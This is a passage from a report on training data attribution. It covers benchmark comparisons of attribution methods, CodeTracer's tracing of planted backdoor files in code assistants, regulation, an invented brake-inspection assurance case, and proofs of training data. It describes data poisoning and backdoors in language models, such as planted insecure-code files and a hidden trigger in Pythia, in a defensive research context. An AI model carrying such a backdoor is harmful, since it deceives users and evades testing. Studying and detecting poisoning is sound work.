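| WildGuard | Safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Rep-Sim | Activations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | Gradients | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad Sim | Gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |

A refusal resembles an unsafe conversation because both contain a harmful request. The gradient methods and Rep-Sim often confused the two, but the classifiers rarely did. A developer who relied on LESS might therefore delete examples that teach the model to refuse. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining still made the model safer.

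The third task is to find the training documents that support a fact. In older tests, those documents shared many words with the question, so BM25 and Rep-Sim often beat other methods. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that a method could no longer find the false "fact" by matching the correct name. The table shows the share of supporting documents that each method ranked in its top 50.

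| Method | Pythia, 1B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Grad Sim | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

Jiao and colleagues write that attribution consistently outperforms the simple methods here. Grad Sim does, but on the largest model it leads Rep-Sim by only 0.001, and LESS scores much lower. The evidence for gradient methods is clearest on Pythia, the oldest of the three models.

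### How far the methods agree

Two methods can do equally well on a benchmark and still trace a model's behaviour to different documents. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods directly: four based on gradients, three on the model's internal states, two on separate models that represent the meaning of texts, and three on shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and had every method score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

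Agreement across the four groups of methods was generally low and varied little between models. The rank correlation between gradient methods and methods based on meaning was negligible. Even within a group, rankings of the full set of documents often agreed only moderately.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 65% only when one method was based on shared words and the other on meaning.

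This second test can show high predictability even when two methods rank different documents as most influential. It fits a separate prediction rule for each output, and the rule can have a negative weight. If one method always ranked documents in the exact reverse order of another, its scores would therefore predict the other's choices perfectly. This may partly explain why plain gradient methods and a Hessian-based one predicted each other well although their rankings barely correlated.

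Schoenegger and Roth suggest that different methods do about equally well in practice because they agree on pairs of documents, but have not tested this. DATE-LM offers a simpler explanation for data selection. Most methods in DATE-LM performed close to random selection, so they had little room to differ.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose a method that supports their claim about influence after other methods had failed to support it. In a dispute over payment for training data, for example, a publisher could present the method that scores its articles highest, and the developer could present the one that scores them lowest. Schoenegger and Roth's comparison of the methods cannot settle who is right, because they did not retrain any model without the documents in question.

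### Tracing planted flaws in code

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, study a case in which they know the right answer because they planted it. Their tool, CodeTracer, starts from a report that a code assistant has suggested insecure code. It then looks for the fine-tuning files that taught the model to do so:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the prompt and the bad suggestion, describes the unsafe behaviour in a fixed format and extracts the harmful lines.
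2. A smaller model converts those lines and each function in the training files into lists of numbers. Each file gets the similarity score of its closest function, and the 500 files with the highest scores go on to the next step.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues collected just over a million Python files from GitHub. In the main tests, they fine-tuned code models on 80,000 of these plus 20 planted files, or 140 for one attack that needs several versions of each file. They tried eight attacks with three kinds of flaw, such as turning off the security check on a web connection. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files and took about 47 seconds and $0.33 per case. It also found the planted files when they were mixed with eight million clean ones.

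The attacks succeeded between 17% and 89% of the time before the search, and at most 3% of the time after Gao and colleagues removed the traced files. CodeTracer selects files only by resemblance, so the evidence that the files, as a group, caused the flaw comes from the removal test.

Gao and colleagues say too little about CodeTracer's false alarms. In the tests with 20 planted files, it wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, so most of the files it flagged were clean. They report a false-positive rate of 0.00 because they divide by all 80,000 clean files. But GPT-4.1 reads only 500 files, about 480 of them clean, and it wrongly flagged 5% to 15% of the clean ones. An engineer can check 60 files by hand, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to accuse a file's author.

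Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related doubt about the false-positive rate. All three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low rate means little unless the clean test files include code that resembles the planted code. The clean files were a random sample from GitHub and probably included some such code, which could explain many of the false alarms. A file that contains the same flaw by accident is a false alarm for someone looking for an attacker, but it may still have helped teach the model the flaw.

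Help Net Security also questions using one model family for both the description and the final decision. Gao and colleagues partly answer this by reporting that other models, including Llama 3.1 70B, gave similar results for one of the three flaws. They also acknowledge that someone could submit a fabricated report to cast suspicion on innocent files, and recommend that a person screen the reports.

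### Without access to the weights or the data

Gradient methods need the model's parameters, which most commercial developers keep secret. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examine what an outsider can do without them. They mainly propose training a substitute model, called a proxy, on the same data and computing the influence scores on that.

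A proxy works fairly well if it belongs to the same design family as the hidden model, even if its size differs. If the outsider can send inputs to the hidden model, the proxy can also learn to imitate its outputs. But when Zhang and colleagues randomly chose a proxy from a different family, its scores did not match the hidden model's, and imitation did not fix this. An outsider who knows nothing about the design therefore has no reliable way to build a proxy.

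Even an untrained model gave scores that were of some use. Such scores could help a developer choose data before training, but they can hardly explain what a particular trained model learned. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the linear datamodeling score cannot test attribution for a specific set of trained parameters. An outsider's proxy could therefore score well on this measure and still give wrong attributions for the model that people use.

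All these options require the outsider to have the training data, because they score individual training examples. An outsider without the data can instead try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given document was in its training set. Even a correct guess doesn't show that any of the model's answers depend on that document.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a detailed summary of their training data. A publisher can learn from this summary whether a developer used a certain kind of source. To estimate the influence of a single article, the publisher would still need to know where it appears in the training set and have either the model's parameters or a suitable proxy.

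## Which trustworthiness claims the evidence can support

Hospitals and regulators ask whether the training data were good enough, whether someone could have tampered with them, and how often the product will fail. Laws and standards now require some developers to answer these questions, mostly with records and tests. Hardly any require developers to measure how much a model depends on its data, and hospitals and regulators rarely ask for an influence score.

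### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main technical duties on providers of high-risk systems. Some of these systems serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as identifying people at a distance. Others are products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Providers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

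Article 10's requirements mostly concern properties of the dataset, and they don't require anyone to find out what the model would do with different data. Someone checking each hospital's images separately might have found little wrong with Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, because the problem was that pneumonia rates differed between hospitals.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 5, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, names data poisoning. Where appropriate, providers must take "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on training data or pre-trained components, or through a model's inputs. The article doesn't specify how many altered examples a system must withstand. Access controls on the image archive or a certificate could each count as a measure. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions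 for use, but the article doesn't require them to state its robustness. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could one day include tests of dependence on data.

Readers of the Act largely agree on how open this wording is. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the duty into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded in a report on the draft Act (JRC, 2023) that a system might comply through safeguards outside the model, but that compliance might not be feasible at all for some high-risk systems that use emerging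 techniques.

Articles 10 and 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Most high-risk systems placed on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A developer who retrains such a system on new data will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

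### Technical standards

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality. The European edition of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), provides measures for 23 characteristics of data, including accuracy, completeness, balance, diversity, representativeness and traceability. The effect of an example on a trained model is not one of the 23. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), sets requirements for managing data quality but does not define detailed methods or metrics.

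Part 2 of a separate series, ISO/IEC 24029, is *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It covers formal methods, which end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A draft Part 3 adds statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of conditions. Both parts call for measuring how a network responds to changed inputs, so a network could do well on every test even if its behaviour depended on a handful of mislabelled training images.

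### Aviation

Articles 10 and 15 apply to aircraft only indirectly. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules, and aviation authorities keep their own procedures for approving products.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has come closest to asking for evidence about dependence on data. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm and lists replaced examples, added noise and labelling errors among the possible causes of instability. A retraining experiment would test this stability directly. But the paper is guidance and sets no numerical limit. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, a step towards firmer rules.

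The industry bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, have worked together on a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It is a process standard, covering development steps and the records that show a developer followed them, so it is unlikely to set a required score for how far a model's results depend on its data.

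### The gap between accuracy and safety

In their report on safety-critical systems, the National Academies put the best accuracy on ImageNet at 97.0%, which is an error rate of 3%. They give one in a billion as a common baseline error rate for a safety-critical system, so 3% is 30 million times too high.

The comparison is rough, though the gap remains large. The 97.0% comes from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet and appears to be the share of images for which the correct label was among the network's five top-ranked labels. The top-ranked label was correct about 84% of the time. Safety engineers also usually state failure rates per hour of operation, not per image.

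Testing can't practically establish a very low failure rate either. If a system passes all *n* independent tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion tests without a failure.

The National Academies therefore expect engineers to build safe systems out of imperfect parts, for example by adding radar to a camera. If each of six detectors misses 3% of obstacles and their errors are independent, all six miss fewer than one obstacle in a billion (0.03⁶ = 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). But six networks that learned from the same badly labelled images would tend to make the same mistakes. Retraining experiments can help check whether the errors are independent. If removing one batch of images makes two detectors fail on the same obstacles, an engineer should not count them as independent safeguards.

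The report also calls for the ability to trace an error "back to either the relevant training data or to violations of the operational domain", meaning the conditions that the training data cover. The National Academies describe attribution as the search for training examples that influence a decision. Research Gap 5 has a narrower aim than tracing errors. It calls for "scalable methods" of explanation and attribution because current methods take too much human labour. The report compares these methods to debuggers, which help an engineer find and repair spurious correlations. Debugging alone is not a basis for certifying an aircraft.

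They are more pessimistic about foundation models, the very large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In their report, which describes the field at the end of 2024, they call traceability for such models virtually impossible so far. Liu and colleagues have since run attribution on very large models, but only on tiny samples of text.

### An assurance case for an inspection classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It starts with one main claim and the conditions under which that claim should hold, then breaks the claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can check. The National Academies report that many industries present their safeguards this way, usually in what is called a "safety case". They also stress that the risk people will tolerate differs between uses, so no general accuracy figure is enough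 to decide whether a system is safe.

In an invented example, a factory makes brake parts and uses a network to classify a photograph of each part as "sound" or "cracked". Parts classified as sound go straight to a load test, and a person examines the rest. The network was trained on 60,000 labelled photographs, 12,000 from each of five suppliers. If 1% of parts are cracked, the network misses 2% of those, and the load test misses 5% of the cracked parts that reach it, then one part in 100,000 leaves the factory cracked. The main claim is that this rate is acceptable and that the network misses no more than 2% of cracked parts.

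A system's purpose also affects which law applies. Under the Omnibus, a system intended solely for quality control unrelated to safety, such as finding scratches in paint, is not a safety component. A system intended to keep cracked brakes off the road is much more closely connected to safety.

Suppose the developer supports the main claim with four smaller ones. As people usually state them, they are too vague to test.

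| Claim | Version that evidence can test |
|---|---|
| No single supplier's data decide the outcome | After retraining without any one supplier's images, the network still misses at most 2% of cracked parts |
| Up to *k* altered examples cannot change a decision | Altering any ten training images cannot get a part past the inspector if the system would otherwise call it cracked |
| Errors can be traced to data | For a stated share of errors, removing at most 50 identified images and retraining corrects the error |
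| Accuracy survives ordinary input changes | The network misses at most 2% of cracked parts under the light, focus and dirt found in the factory |

**Suppliers.** The developer retrains without each supplier in turn. This takes 60 runs, ten without each of the five suppliers and ten with all the data. If the miss rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.13 points, so a change of about 0.3 points or more would be distinguishable from seed variation. Another ten runs, each without 12,000 random images, would show how much of any increase in the miss rate comes from having less data.

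This is strong evidence because there are only five suppliers, so the developer can test every case instead of searching for the worst one. A high Model Sureness score could not replace this test, since it shows only that some part of the data is enough. But if two suppliers bought photographs from the same source, removing one supplier's data leaves copies of those photographs in the other's. The experiment also covers only the loss of a supplier's data and does not test for sabotage by that supplier.

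Voting could support a claim about sabotage by a supplier. The developer would train five networks, each on a different supplier's images, and take the majority vote. If four vote "sound" and one votes "cracked", changing all of one supplier's images can at worst make the vote 3 to 2, still in favor of "sound". However, each network would learn from only a fifth of the data and from one supplier's cameras, which will probably make it less accurate.

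**Altered images.** Claims about resistance to altered images need a proof. The developer could use a hash function to split the images among 50 networks and count a tied vote as "cracked". Each altered image can change at most two votes, so ten can change at most 20. If the factory lets a part skip human inspection only when at least 46 networks vote "sound", at least 26 would have voted "sound" without the tampering. Ten altered images therefore cannot make a part skip inspection if the networks would have voted "cracked" without them.

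The proof is about as strong as evidence gets, but it covers changes to only ten of the 12,000 images that a dishonest supplier could alter. Each network trains on only 1,200 images, which can make it less accurate, and a less accurate network will send more sound parts to the inspector. If all 50 networks start from the same pre-trained model, tampering with that model could affect every vote.

**Tracing errors.** The developer draws a random sample of 40 errors. For each one, the developer uses an attribution method to pick up to 50 training images, then retrains the network without them. For comparison, the developer repeats the retraining with the same number of random images with the same label removed instead. If removing the identified images corrects 24 of the 40 errors and removing random ones corrects hardly any, the method can trace about 60% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval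 of roughly 45% to 74%. If MAGIC needs as much computation per output as it did on CIFAR-10, applying it to 40 errors would take as much computation as 120 to 200 training runs, in addition to retraining the 80 networks.

The retraining makes this evidence moderately strong. Attribution scores alone would be weak evidence, partly because a developer could try several methods and report the most convenient one. The developer should therefore choose the method before seeing the results. Some errors also can't be traced to any training images. If no supplier photographed a certain kind of crack, the error comes from a gap in the data, and the developer should collect more.

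**Input changes.** The factory can photograph cracked parts in poor light, slightly out of focus or covered in dust. If the network catches all 150 of 150 different cracked parts under one of these conditions, its miss rate under that condition is below 2% with 95% confidence. This is the cheapest of the four tests and needs no access to the training data.

Its weakness is that it covers only the conditions someone chose to test. A new lamp or an oil film may cause trouble nobody tested for, and several changes together may do more harm than each alone. A verifier could add a proof that the model tolerates tiny changes to pixels, but the National Academies point out that such simple changes often can't describe real ones, such as a change in the weather.

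Even if all four claims hold, the case needs ordinary test results, because stable decisions can be consistently wrong. It also needs to specify which model each result covers. The supplier test describes the learning algorithm, while the input test describes the installed network. The voting certificate covers only the ensemble, so the factory can rely on it only if it installs the ensemble. Retraining a network changes the system, and the National Academies note that most safety rules already require new tests when a manufacturer changes a system.

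### Checking that the data are the real data

Three of the four claims depend on the network having learned from exactly the 60,000 images in the file, which an outsider can't easily check. A developer could hand over a clean dataset but install a network that also learned from several hundred other images, in which case only the input test would remain valid.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, proves that nobody has changed the dataset since the developer published the hash, but not that the developer trained the model on it. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can now order companies to give access and to keep data and documents, but an inspector who receives a dataset still has to find out whether the developer trained the model on it.

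In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a solution in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They call any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model a proof of training data. In outline, theirs works like this:

1. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, so that nobody can pick a starting point or data order that suits a hidden purpose.
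2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data came between them.
3. The verifier picks some stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training there and compares the resulting parameters with the recorded ones.
4. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint fits the data it has supposedly just seen unusually well. Networks overfit recent examples for a while, so data that the developer lists but never used will not show this effect.

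The check on recent examples takes far less computation than repeating the training. In experiments, the procedure caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known from earlier research on proving that a training run took place.

Small additions of hidden data are harder to catch. If a developer trains on hidden images in only one of 100 stretches, a verifier who repeats five stretches chosen at random has a 5% chance of including that one. The check on recent examples tests for listed data that the model never saw, so it is less suited to finding a few unlisted images. Repeated training on graphics processors also rarely gives exactly the same numbers, so the verifier has to allow small differences, and a small amount of hidden data might produce differences of a similar size.

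In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed how to repeat training exactly. The developer trains at higher precision than necessary, rounds the results, and records how it rounded the close cases. An auditor who follows the same record gets exactly the same model, even on a different type of graphics processor. They demonstrated this on ResNet-50 and GPT-2. Requiring an exact match removes the tolerance that could conceal the use of hidden data, but the auditor has to repeat the training and see the data.

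Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data that went into it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system for training. For a network with 10 million parameters, the proof for one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes to produce and a fraction of a second to check. One pass through the factory's 60,000 images takes 3,750 such steps, which would need about 39 days of proving, and the method is far too slow for a large language model.

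All these procedures link a dataset to a model, but a proof that the network learned from 60,000 images doesn't show that their labels are right or that the suppliers are honest. The verifier also has to confirm that the model in the factory is the one in the proof, and a customer can't do this just by sending it inputs.

### Whether to demand evidence about data

The argument for demanding evidence from the training data rests largely on backdoors. Souly and colleagues planted one in Pythia that barely affected its benchmark scores. A tester who tried phrases at random would be very unlikely to find a trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. If behavioural tests miss the trigger, it may be visible only in the training data.

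This is a good argument for controlling where data come from, screening them and, where possible, using certificates, but a weaker one for attribution. An attribution method like CodeTracer works backward from an output to its causes, so someone has to notice the bad output first. Attribution can help clean up after a backdoor is discovered, but it can't show that a model has none.

Sceptics object that data evidence is too imprecise or too expensive to certify anything. For single examples in large models, their case is stronger. The effect of one example is often smaller than the differences between random seeds, attribution methods disagree, and a product that relies on a vote of 500 full-sized language models is unrealistic. Safeguards outside the model can reduce a risk, as the JRC points out, and in many cases they are cheaper. Evidence about dependence on data also cannot establish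 a failure rate of one in a billion.

The objection is much weaker for a small model and a whole source of data. Testing how far the brake classifier depends on each supplier would take seventy training runs, including the runs for comparison. Even at an hour each, they would take less than three days on one graphics processor. EASA already asks a related question about the stability of the learning algorithm. A regulator could ask for such an experiment now, as long as it specified the sources to remove, the number of repeats and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. For a large language model, the same experiment would require repeating pretraining once for every source.
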